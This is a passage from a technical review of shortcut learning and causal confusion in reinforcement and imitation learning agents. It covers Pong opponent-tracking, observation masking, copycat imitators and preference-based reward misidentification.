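The game moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two heights was 99.6%. Kendall's rank correlation was 96.4%, which means that in about 98% of pairs of recorded frames, the paddle was higher in the frame where the ball was higher.

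A rough calculation shows that the opponent's height predicts the ball's height accurately enough to play by. With a correlation of r between the two heights, the prediction error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the ball's height, or about 9% of it here. If the ball's height varies evenly over a range of 156 pixels, its standard deviation is 45 pixels, so the typical error is about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that centres it on the opponent's height has 8 pixels to spare in each direction and should reach most balls.

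The opponent is also easy to see because its paddle is larger than the ball, which flickers on the screen. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the paddle is nearly as predictive as the ball and probably more available.

### How named concepts exposed the shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues found the problem by using an agent whose decisions a person can read. A program turns the latest frames into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed functions then use this list to compute named quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's velocity. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and the researchers convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a quantity exceeds a threshold. They call this design a concept bottleneck because information can reach the action only through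 the named concepts.

Following the tree's path in one *Pong* position showed that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. This led to a closer look at the opponent's movement, which showed that the opponent tracks the ball.

Importance maps, which work like the saliency maps in the *Sonic* experiment, had not revealed the problem. For ordinary pixel-based agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles. This was consistent with good play, since a good player would watch the ball to hit it and the opponent to aim past it. The maps correctly marked the opponent as important but couldn't show how the agent used that information. In *Sonic*, a map was enough to raise suspicion because a good player doesn't need the scoreboard.

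Delfosse and colleagues suggest that their agent watched the opponent instead of the ball because the ball flickers. This explanation fits agents that see pixels better than it fits the concept agent, whose object list came from a tool described in *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023). The tool reads objects from the console's memory and can keep track of them while they blink, so the flicker may never have reached the concept agent.

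### Hiding the opponent and holding it still

The researchers confirmed the shortcut with two tests. In the first, they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing as usual. Both the pixel agents and the concept agents dropped to about the level of random play. The game is still learnable in this form, since agents trained on it do as well as agents trained on ordinary *Pong*. But the original agents had never been trained on a screen with only one paddle, and an unfamiliar input can disrupt a network even if it wasn't relying on the missing object.

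In the second test, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball and starts again when the agent hits it back. Every object stays on the screen and the agent's task is the same, but the opponent's height no longer indicates where the ball is. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on agents trained with six algorithms. Agents trained with four of them scored 18 to 20 in ordinary matches and −15 to −18 against the idle opponent. Those trained with a fifth, C51, fell from 5 to −13.

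The exception was IMPALA, which fell only from 9 to 6. The researchers think its way of collecting data and updating the policy may explain this, but they didn't test that. IMPALA was also weaker than most of the others to begin with, so it may have learned less from the opponent's movements.

### A cue for the ball or a goal of its own

Delfosse and colleagues describe the failure as goal misalignment, but "spurious cue" seems a better description. An agent that aims to stay level with the opponent would fail against an idle opponent, and so would an agent that aims to return the ball but judges the ball's height from the opponent's height. The two tests don't distinguish between these agents.

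To separate them, we would need an agent that can notice when the cue has stopped working, as the agent with the coloured spheres could. A *Pong* agent typically acts on the last few frames and never trained against an opponent whose position was an unreliable cue, so it has little reason to change its method when it misses one ball after another. Unlike the CoinRun agent's behaviour, its behaviour doesn't look much like the skilled pursuit of another goal, because a paddle hardly has to move to stay level with a motionless opponent.

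The distinction matters less for observation design here than it did for the robot and the lamp, because an agent that can't see the opponent or infer its position can neither follow the opponent for its own sake nor use it to find the ball.

### Removing the opponent from the input

Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the concept agent's list of objects and retrained the agent, a step they call concept pruning. The new agent averaged 17.5 in ordinary *Pong*, compared with 17.2 for the agent that could see the opponent, a difference well within the variation between runs. It also played well when the opponent was invisible.

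The ordinary score is the more informative of these results because it shows that the agent could play without the opponent's position and scored no worse. An agent that never receives that position gets the same input whether or not the opponent is visible, so it was bound to pass the hidden-opponent test if it could play at all. It couldn't aim away from an opponent it didn't see, but steep shots were hard enough to reach anyway. The researchers also removed colours, several relations and two redundant actions from this agent, but none of those changes is likely to explain why it stopped depending on the opponent.

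The pruning worked even though the agent can still estimate the opponent's hidden position from the ball, which the opponent follows. This leak is harmless because the agent has to use the ball, the intended cue, to exploit it, whereas the leak in the rotated *Zelda* view did harm by letting the agent ignore the key and the door.

A person read the decision tree and then chose which features to remove. An automatic method that kept whichever features predicted the right action would probably have kept the ones describing the opponent.

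Delfosse and colleagues also tried changing the reward. A player scores mostly by hitting the ball with the edge of the paddle, so an agent moving at random takes about 2,200 steps to score its first point. They added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, which cut this to about 820 steps. They observed that agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent, although it remained in view. This is weaker evidence than the pruning result, because they don't report test scores for it and the opponent's height would still have been a good guide to the new reward.

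### Six ways to show the same game

The pruning experiment might suggest that agents generalise better when they receive clean lists of objects instead of raw images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tested this by training the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization, on six input formats, all of which included the opponent.

All six kinds of agent scored a perfect 21 in ordinary *Pong*. The table shows their scores in the separating tests, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each format had three agents, each with its own random seed, and each agent played ten matches. In the "repeated actions" test, the agent's previous action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time, as in training.

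| Input | What the agent receives | Idle opponent | Idle opponent, repeated actions | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The whole image in greyscale | −4.38 (−11 to 0) | −7.06 (−10 to −4) | – |
| Object masks | Objects as drawn, on a blank background | 20.00 (20 to 20) | 12.06 (10 to 15) | 21.00 |
| Binary masks | A white box in place of each object | 11.25 (−2 to 20) | 11.56 (5 to 16) | 21.00 |
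| Class masks | A box whose shade shows the type of object | 8.25 (3 to 14) | 2.62 (−4 to 9) | 21.00 |
| Planes | A separate image of white boxes for each type of object | 12.44 (−1 to 20) | 16.88 (16 to 18) | 21.00 |
| Feature vector | A list of numbers giving each object's position and other properties | −21.00 (−21 to −21) | −19.25 (−21 to −16) | −20.88 |

Agents given the feature vector, the most abstract of these inputs, lost every point to an idle opponent. The masks did better than either the pixels or the vector, but it is much less clear which mask is best. Several of the intervals are wide, and the order changes with the repeated actions, where planes take first place and object masks drop from first to second. The test with repeated actions is probably the better guide, because without the repeats a match may unfold almost the same way each time, so one lucky or unlucky pattern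 of play can decide the whole score.

The masked agents won every point when the opponent was hidden but lost many when it was idle. Some may have been using the opponent when it was visible and the ball when it wasn't. Or the idle opponent may have sent the ball back from unusual positions, producing rallies the agents hadn't practised. Either way, a designer who had run only the hidden-opponent test would have overestimated the agents' robustness.

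The paper attributes the masks' success to combining them with a convolutional network. The masks leave only objects in the image, and the network processes neighbouring pixels together. Because the ball touches the agent's paddle, the network should tend to connect the paddle with the ball rather than with the opponent on the far side of the screen.

This fits the overall pattern, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The pixel agents also had a convolutional network, so nearness alone can't have been enough. *Pong* has very little background, so it isn't obvious why blanking it should matter so much. The vector agents differed from the masked agents in several ways at once. They had a different kind of network, two frames of history instead of four, and positions in fixed screen coordinates, which Derstroff and colleagues found to be less robust than relative ones in modified games. But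 relative distances alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because the concept agent received the distance from its paddle to the ball and still used the distance to the opponent.

The results also depend on the training algorithm. On ordinary pixels, an agent trained with C51 scored 18.00 against the idle opponent, nearly as much as agents trained on object masks. With repeated actions it scored only 1.25, and C51 did far worse still in the tests by Blüml and colleagues. The 18.00 is therefore poor evidence that C51 had learned to watch the ball, and it shows how much a single test condition can overstate an agent's ability.

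The comparison does show that abstraction alone doesn't solve the problem. The vector also doesn't seem to have failed for lack of information. A binary mask gives each object's position and size without identifying the object, so it contains less information than the vector, yet its agents did much better. The vector was similar in kind to the list of objects used by the pruned concept agent, which succeeded. The list made it easy for a person to find the opponent and delete it, and deleting it forced the agent to use the ball.

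### Easier games and human players

Blüml and colleagues asked whether *Pong* was an isolated case. They built HackAtari, which creates more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory as the game runs. For example, it holds the *Pong* opponent still by checking the ball's horizontal speed and resetting the opponent to its previous height whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. Most of the variations either change only a game's colours or make it easier, in which case greater difficulty can't explain an agent's failure.

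They measured the change in an agent's score relative to random play:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

Here M is the agent's score in the original game, R is the score of random play, and M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the variation. A change of −100% means the agent has fallen to the level of random play. Proximal policy optimization scored 18 in *Pong* and −15 against the idle opponent. If random play scores about −20.7 in both versions, that is a change of −85%. IMPALA's change is −10%.

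To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games. The paper gives the number of players as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. Average scores rose in 13 games. They fell slightly in *BankHeist*, where the variation added police cars, and clearly in *MsPacman*, where it changed the maze. Everyone played the variation last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

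The agents did much worse. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents lost even more. The concept agents lost the least, with scores falling by less than 30% in nine games.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently learn shortcuts, which is plausible, but a drop in score alone doesn't show why an agent failed. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, and she can punch the monkeys that attack her. When the researchers removed the monkeys and the other dangers, the scores of all six pixel-based algorithms fell from thousands of points to fewer than 100. But Delfosse and colleagues had already found that punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the joey, and that agents learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The reward favoured the wrong behaviour, and removing the monkeys removed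 the source of the points. *Pong* provides stronger evidence of a shortcut because researchers identified the cue, broke its link with the ball, and showed that agents could play without it.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), the newest work from the same group, repeats the general finding. The researchers rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors and tested agents on modified versions of 15 of them. The agents performed worse on most modifications, including simplifications. The researchers caution that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret.

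Their software also makes better experiments practical. An agent can now train for 100 million steps in under an hour from pixels, or in under 17 minutes from a list of objects. Three seeds per format are few, given how much the agents in the colour maze differed. Training a hundred *Pong* agents on each input would show whether the vector always leads to the shortcut and how often pixels do.

### New colours, stopped cars and a hidden river

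Object-based inputs do protect agents against changes in appearance. The next table uses results for two other games from the study of six input formats. In *Boxing*, the researchers recoloured the fighters. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they either painted all the cars black or stopped them at the edge of the screen, which left the road clear.

| Game and test | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Feature vector |
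|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*, original | 96.3 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| *Boxing*, new colours | −2.4 | 76.8 | 96.2 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| *Freeway*, original | 31.8 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 30.4 |
| *Freeway*, black cars | 23.1 | 22.4 | 33.4 | 33.3 | 30.3 |
| *Freeway*, cars stopped | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

A change of colour barely affects agents whose inputs leave out colour. Object masks protect less because they keep the objects' original appearance. But when the cars stopped, agents failed with every format, although the chicken only had to walk straight across. Each format still showed where the cars were from frame to frame, and the agents had apparently learned to time their steps to moving traffic. A mask can't remove a regularity in how objects move if the agent needs to see those objects. Blüml and colleagues likewise found across their 15 games that object-based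 agents coped well with new colours and badly with most changes to the gameplay.

Masks can also hide something the agent needs. In *Riverraid*, the player flies a jet along a river and has to avoid the banks. The masks remove the river as part of the background. Training scores were still similar, at 7,939 to 8,160 for the masked agents and 7,849 for the pixel agents. The masked agents had evidently learned the river's course through repeated play, presumably using the enemies and other objects along the way as landmarks.

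The researchers then replaced the river with a straight channel of constant width. The masked agents' scores fell by nearly two thirds, to between 2,705 and 2,932 points. The pixel agents, which could see the banks, lost about 15%, and a pixel agent trained with another algorithm, DQN, improved from 8,987 to 13,066. New colours reversed the ranking. In one colour scheme, the pixel agents scored 393 points, while every kind of masked agent stayed above 7,600. The masks that made the agents robust to colour also left them no way to respond to a new river, and this weakness was not visible in their training scores.

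*OCAtari* had warned in 2023 that leaving out the background is harmless in *Pong* but can cause trouble in *MsPacman*, where the background is the maze. Pixel agents could see the maze, but they still scored only 168 in the second maze, which none of the agents had reached in training, compared with 3,174 in the maze they had trained on. The masked agents dropped to between 264 and 435. Training on several mazes would have given the pixel agents an incentive to use the walls, but the masked agents' observations would still have left them out.

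## Imitation learning: brake lights and past actions mistaken for causes

The *Pong* agents learned from reward, so any cue that failed during training would have lost them points. An agent trained by behavioural cloning instead learns only to predict an expert's recorded actions. Its predictions don't change the recordings, so during training it never experiences the consequences of acting on a bad cue.

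*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings of the road and the dashboard, but the dashboard is masked for one of them. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well in the recordings, but only the one with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, which happens only once the car is already braking.

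Causal confusion occurs when an imitator mistakes a correlate or an effect of the expert's action for its cause. The telltale symptom is that the imitator does worse when it receives more information.

### Why held-out recordings hide the fault

A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. In de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, the confounder is the previous moment, Z_t = [X_{t−1}, A_{t−1}], where X is the state and A is the expert's action. In the car, it affects the driver's next action and the light by separate routes:

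previous scene → pedestrian in view now → driver brakes now

previous scene → driver was already braking → light on now

The light therefore predicts braking without causing it. Researchers usually test a supervised model on recordings they left out of training, but the expert drove in those too, so the light predicts braking just as well there. The light stops being a reliable predictor only when the network drives, because it then depends on the network's own earlier actions.

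Someone has to intervene to find the true causes. If a tester switched the light on by hand, the expert wouldn't brake. In causal notation, a robust imitator has to learn P(A | do(X)), the expert's response when someone sets X, instead of P(A | X), the response that accompanies X in the recordings.

Statistical tests on the recordings may not be able to replace the intervention. De Haan and colleagues tried one on MountainCar, a simple control task with two state variables that the expert used. These variables shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the previous action, which the expert didn't use, shared 0.654. Once the test took account of the previous moment, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none was a cause. The test failed because each state in this task follows exactly from the one before, so the current state adds no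 information once the previous moment is known.

### Adding the previous action to the input

To produce causal confusion deliberately, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observation in MountainCar, in Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and in the Atari games *Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. The action appeared as an extra number in the first two tasks and as a white digit on the screen in the games. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same demonstrations, replacing the number with noise or leaving out the digit.

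Every imitator had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Imitators that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In *Pong*, the imitator that saw the digit predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the other imitator did, but played worse.

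The same pattern appears in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained imitators in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without a history of the car's positions. Perplexity measures prediction error on held-out data, so lower is better.

| Input | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
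| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

With history, the imitator predicted the expert better but drove little more than half as far and collided nearly twice as often. The collision counts vary so much that they would be weak evidence alone, but driving was worse on all three measures. The table doesn't show which part of the history made the driving worse. A record of positions reveals past steering and braking, but it also contains other information.

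### Searching for the right mask

De Haan and colleagues' remedy amounts to an automatic search for a better observation design. It starts with an observation made up of n separate variables. A mask G is a list of n ones and zeros that says which variables the policy may use. For every training example, the software draws a random mask, sets the hidden variables to zero, and gives the network both the masked observation and the mask:

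π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Because the network also receives G, it can distinguish a variable hidden by the mask from one whose value is zero. After training, this one network contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible masks.

The next step is to find the mask that works when the imitator acts for itself. If a reward is available, the agent plays an episode with one mask and records the total reward. A linear regression over the episodes so far then gives each variable a weight, w_i, according to whether episodes went better with it visible. The software draws the next mask, G, with probability proportional to exp(w·G), so helpful variables appear more often. At the end, it keeps the most probable mask. *Pong* has 30 variables, so there are more than a billion possible masks, but the regression estimates only 30 weights.

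If an expert is available instead, the software runs a mixture of the masked policies to find the situations in which they disagree most, such as when a pedestrian is ahead and the brake light is off. The expert then says what to do in those situations, and the software scores each mask by how well its policy matches the expert's answers.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the search by reward found the correct mask and nearly closed the gap within tens of episodes. GAIL took about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. The search by expert queries needed far fewer answers than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations the imitator gets into and the imitator retrains on them. DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

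The Atari games were harder because pixels aren't the separate variables the method requires. De Haan and colleagues trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. The search by reward brought the imitators in *Pong* and *UpNDown* to the level they reached with compressed images and no digit, and it also helped in *Enduro*. Expert queries didn't work in any of the three games.

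In *Pong*, the search discarded the digit and kept the ball and both paddles. Delfosse and colleagues later found that the opponent's paddle can also be a shortcut, but this search could hardly have exposed it. The search scores masks by their reward in the ordinary game, where the opponent always tracks the ball. It can therefore find cues that fail when the imitator takes over from the expert, but not cues that would fail only in a changed game.

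The method also depends on variables that don't mix causes with other things. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar variables by rotating them, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with reward-based search and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) relaxes this requirement by letting parts of the observation influence one another, but each part must still keep the same meaning throughout.

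### The copycat problem

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input by hand. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020), the imitators could infer it from two successive observations. In both cases, the previous action leaked information about the action the imitator was trained to predict.

Suppose a recording contains 100 decisions at a traffic light. The driver brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates. An imitator that always repeats the driver's previous action is right 99 times out of 100, but when it drives the car, it never leaves the light. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the observation history makes past actions easy to recover. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues,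 2026) groups it with the inertia problem, in which a driving agent that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine. They tested six simulated robots whose observations gave joint positions but no velocities. The prediction error was about three to nearly 40 times smaller for the imitators than for the experts, so the imitators repeated themselves far more. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

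Even so, the history helped in five of the six tasks, where imitators with two observations earned more reward than those with one. Hiding the history would have stopped the copying but also removed the only evidence of speed.

An early remedy randomly blanks past observations during training so that the agent can't depend on them. It did badly on the simulated robots. In Walker2d, which has two legs, it cut the reward from 592 to 283.

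Wen and colleagues tried to remove only the harmful part of the history. Their network compresses the observations into a summary and chooses the action from it. A second network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action from the summary, and training penalises the first network when the adversary succeeds. But consecutive actions are similar, so a summary with no information about the previous action would contain little about the next one. The researchers therefore also give the adversary the correct next action. The summary then helps the adversary only if it contains information about the previous action that the next action doesn't provide, so training removes only that information.

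The reward rose from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2d, where the expert scored 2,428, and from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper, where the expert scored 1,780. When the adversary did not get the next action as an extra input, the reward in Hopper reached only 322. The method brought no significant gain when the observations were images.

### Predicting the change in action

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, designed a network for images. One part, the memory, receives the current and past images and learns to predict the change in the expert's action, a_t − a_{t−1}. Copying the previous action doesn't help with this prediction, because the change is zero whenever the expert repeats an action. Another part receives the current image and the memory's internal summary, and chooses the action. Its training can't alter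 the memory, because that would let the network go back to copying the previous action.

They tested it in the driving simulator CARLA, on 25 routes in each of four kinds of weather. The table shows how many of the 100 runs each method completed in the town and weather used for training.

| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Plain cloning with history | 67.1 | 34.1 |
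| Randomly dropping past images | 70.1 | 35.6 |
| Adversary | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| Extra weight on moments when the action changes | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| DAgger | 69.7 | 42.7 |
| Residual prediction | 78.1 | 52.0 |

History helped a great deal here but hurt in the driving experiment by Wang and colleagues. One likely reason is that the CARLA agents didn't receive the car's speed and had to infer it from past images.

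Residual prediction did best, but it's less clear that predicting changes was the reason. When Chuang and colleagues trained the memory to predict the previous action, which was the information they wanted to exclude, the agent still completed 47.0 runs in dense traffic. Much of the gain over 34.1 must therefore come from other parts of the design, such as the separate route for the current image.

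Another test supports their account of the fault more directly. They took moments when the car was moving and the agent had chosen to keep going, and replaced every past image with a copy of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The road ahead was clear, so a good driver would still go. Plain cloning switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases, compared with 16.18% for residual prediction.

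### History in newer policies

Whether an imitator copies its past actions also depends on its architecture. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on two kinds of robot policy. Regression policies, which output an action directly, still copied their past actions more than the experts did. Diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a sequence of actions, relied on past actions too little, and far less than the experts did, even with a long history as input.

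Torne and colleagues therefore trained diffusion policies to output their past actions as well as their future ones, which forces the network to retain information that earlier remedies removed. This roughly tripled the success rates of policies with long histories. In tasks that depended on memory, such as putting a block back where it came from, the policies reached 80% success, while existing methods failed entirely.

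*BPP* (2026) instead shows the policy only selected frames that mark meaningful moments. It argues that long histories contain many spurious cues besides past actions. Torne and colleagues object that such selection may discard something the robot needs later. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to direct an imitator's attention within an image, but its designers say it isn't meant to prevent copying over time.

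Ordinary driving data make copying hard to detect because a car's motion over the next few seconds usually follows from its motion over the last second. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested for copying by keeping one second of history fixed and changing the destination. They generated 9,096 scenes from 3,888 real traffic scenes, with goals that required turning, changing lane or going straight. They then ran the planner in a closed-loop simulator, where each of its moves affects its next input.

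An imitation planner reached the goal in 51.0% of the original scenes but only 20.6% of the new set. This drop is poor evidence of copying because the planner doesn't receive the destination. It predicts six possible paths and follows the most probable one, so it couldn't respond to the change of goal. Zhou and colleagues recognised that the comparison was unfair and also let it follow whichever of the six paths came nearest to the goal, which raised its success rate to 30.8%.

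Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 49.6%, but collisions rose from 15.6% to 22.3%, and the share of runs that left the road rose from 8.9% to 26.8%. The combined planner also received the destination as an input, so the gain doesn't come from the reward alone. The destination wasn't enough either, since a planner that received it and learned only from reward reached 4.1% of the goals.

### When the shortcut is the exact solution

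In the brake-light example, enough varied data could in principle show that the cue is misleading. But Guo and colleagues argued in November 2026 that some set-ups build the shortcut into the problem.

The goal was to improve a robot on site without retraining its large base model. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and a small additional network, the residual head, learns to correct the base model's action. If the base model outputs a_b and the operator does a_h, the head should output the difference, a_h − a_b. Giving the head a_b as an input seems natural, because the correction depends on it.

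But if the head outputs Δ, its error is

Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that learns the operator's whole action from scratch. The two errors are equal for every example, so if the head can represent any function of its inputs, the two learning problems have the same solutions, however large the training set. The head can cancel a_b, which is one of its inputs, leaving it to learn the entire task from a few takeovers.

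Guo and colleagues address this by withholding the base action and giving the head only the size of the proposed step. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base model succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a head that received the base action lowered success to 40.0%, while adding one that didn't raised it to 95.0%. If these percentages come from ten trials at each of four positions, as they appear to, the fall from 23 successes to 16 could be chance, but the rise to 38 is too large for that. The head that received the base action did increase the share of the target the pad covered, from 39.3% with the base model alone to 50.9%.

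The theorem shows only that the head has to solve the whole task, which is a weaker result than the phrase "causal confusion" suggests. This is a serious problem for a small network with little data, but with unlimited data, a large enough head would learn to do what the operator does, and cancelling the base model would do no harm. Hiding a_b also doesn't strictly remove the information it carries, because the base model computes a_b from images and joint positions that the head also receives. The mask probably works because reconstructing a_b from these inputs is too hard for a small head.

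### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs a model receives between training and use. In imitation learning, the policy causes this shift itself when its mistakes lead it to states the expert rarely or never visited (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that this shift, rather than causal confusion, explains the failures.

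Their main objection concerns the confounder. De Haan and colleagues' imitators received the full state, so nothing that influenced the expert's action was hidden from them. With unlimited data that covers every situation, plain cloning would learn the right policy even with the previous action in view. Spencer and colleagues therefore blame limited data, or a network that can't represent the expert's policy. Some error is then unavoidable, and it grows through feedback. If an imitator errs on a share ε of the expert's states, its expected cost over T steps satisfies

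J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π*) is the expert's cost. With one error in 1,000 steps and a run of 100, the bound allows up to 10 mistakes, against 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

They distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's policy, and more data is enough. In the hard regime, it can't, and the expert never visits some of the states that the imitator reaches, so the imitator needs the expert's help there. The "Goldilocks" regime is in between, and there the expert visits every state that the imitator reaches, but some only rarely. If the imitator visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, giving extra weight to the rare examples can correct the shift without new demonstrations.

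The traffic light could be a case of this kind. The light is green and the driver's previous action was to brake in only one of the 100 recorded decisions. A copycat car spends almost its entire run in that situation, so C is close to 100, and the correction would count that one example about 100 times as heavily. Calculating the weights requires a simulator in which the imitator can drive.

As evidence, Spencer and colleagues show that plain cloning does well on standard control tasks, such as Hopper, where it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. They also report that stronger optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results in settings where earlier papers had found cloning weak. But plain cloning did so well on these tasks that they can't show whether the correction helps.

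Spencer and colleagues seem to be right about the original experiments. The imitators had all the information they needed, and in some tasks more demonstrations closed the gap. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) in effect accepts the point about hidden variables, but keeps the term "causal confusion" for spurious correlations that arise without them and treats hidden confounding as a separate problem.

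The disagreement matters more when the expert knows something the imitator can't observe. Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning can then fail even with unlimited data. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* that imitation is possible under some conditions and impossible under others when the distribution of the missing information changes arbitrarily.

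A maze experiment in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how this can happen. The expert steers a simulated four-legged robot and knows which way it faces, but the imitator has only a compass, which a hidden wind disturbs. In the recordings, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, so an ordinary imitator learns to follow it. When the wind changes, the imitator steers into walls. Giving some recordings more weight wouldn't reliably help, because the same compass reading now requires a different turn.

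Tagor and colleagues use a causal diagram to choose which inputs to hide from the imitator. The imitator may use only a set of variables that blocks every non-causal path between its action and the outcome. This excludes the compass and keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities. Imitators that ignored the diagram had almost no success, while the two new methods that used it averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate. However, the designer has to know the diagram, including where hidden influences such as the wind enter it.

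Their results also support part of Spencer and colleagues' case, since hiding the misleading cue didn't remove the feedback problem. Plain cloning with the correct inputs reached 88.9% of the expert's performance in a medium maze but only 71.2% in a large one, because small errors accumulated until the robot left the part of the maze that the recordings covered.

### When the learned reward is wrong

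Most of these are capability failures caused by a spurious cue, so we can learn little about goals from them. A car that never pulls away, for example, isn't skilfully pursuing something else. The error is in the goal when an agent learns its reward function from human judgements and then trains on that function.

In preference-based reward learning, a person compares pairs of recorded behaviours, and a network learns a reward r that predicts the choices. The usual model gives the probability that the person prefers behaviour B to behaviour A as

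P(B preferred) = e^{r(B)} / (e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)})

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward, so they could check what the network had learned.

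| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted new preferences well but still produced poor behaviour. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Under the learned reward, this policy scored 45.0, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4, so the training algorithm had succeeded in finding behaviour that scored well under the learned reward. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, in contrast to goal misgeneralization, where the true reward is present throughout training.

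As with the brake light, held-out data didn't reveal the fault, because the held-out comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training comparisons. Reinforcement learning then optimised for high reward in situations that the comparisons didn't cover. Some reward networks with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Hiding irrelevant features from the reward network helped in Reacher. Fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, which is why the network rewarded spinning. Performance improved almost steadily as the researchers removed more joint angles and velocities from the input.

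The same approach didn't help with feeding, because the reward network needed the misleading feature for that task. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The signed difference becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

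For itch scratching, adding information worked better than removing it. The reward network already received everything needed to work out whether the robot had scratched properly, but performance improved sharply only when the researchers added a feature that encoded this directly. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, this made the right cue more available.

In a separate feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues removed task-relevant information about the food from the observation, and the success rate with the learned reward fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time, because the true reward still depended on what happened to the food.

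## Robot arms: withholding the arm's own position

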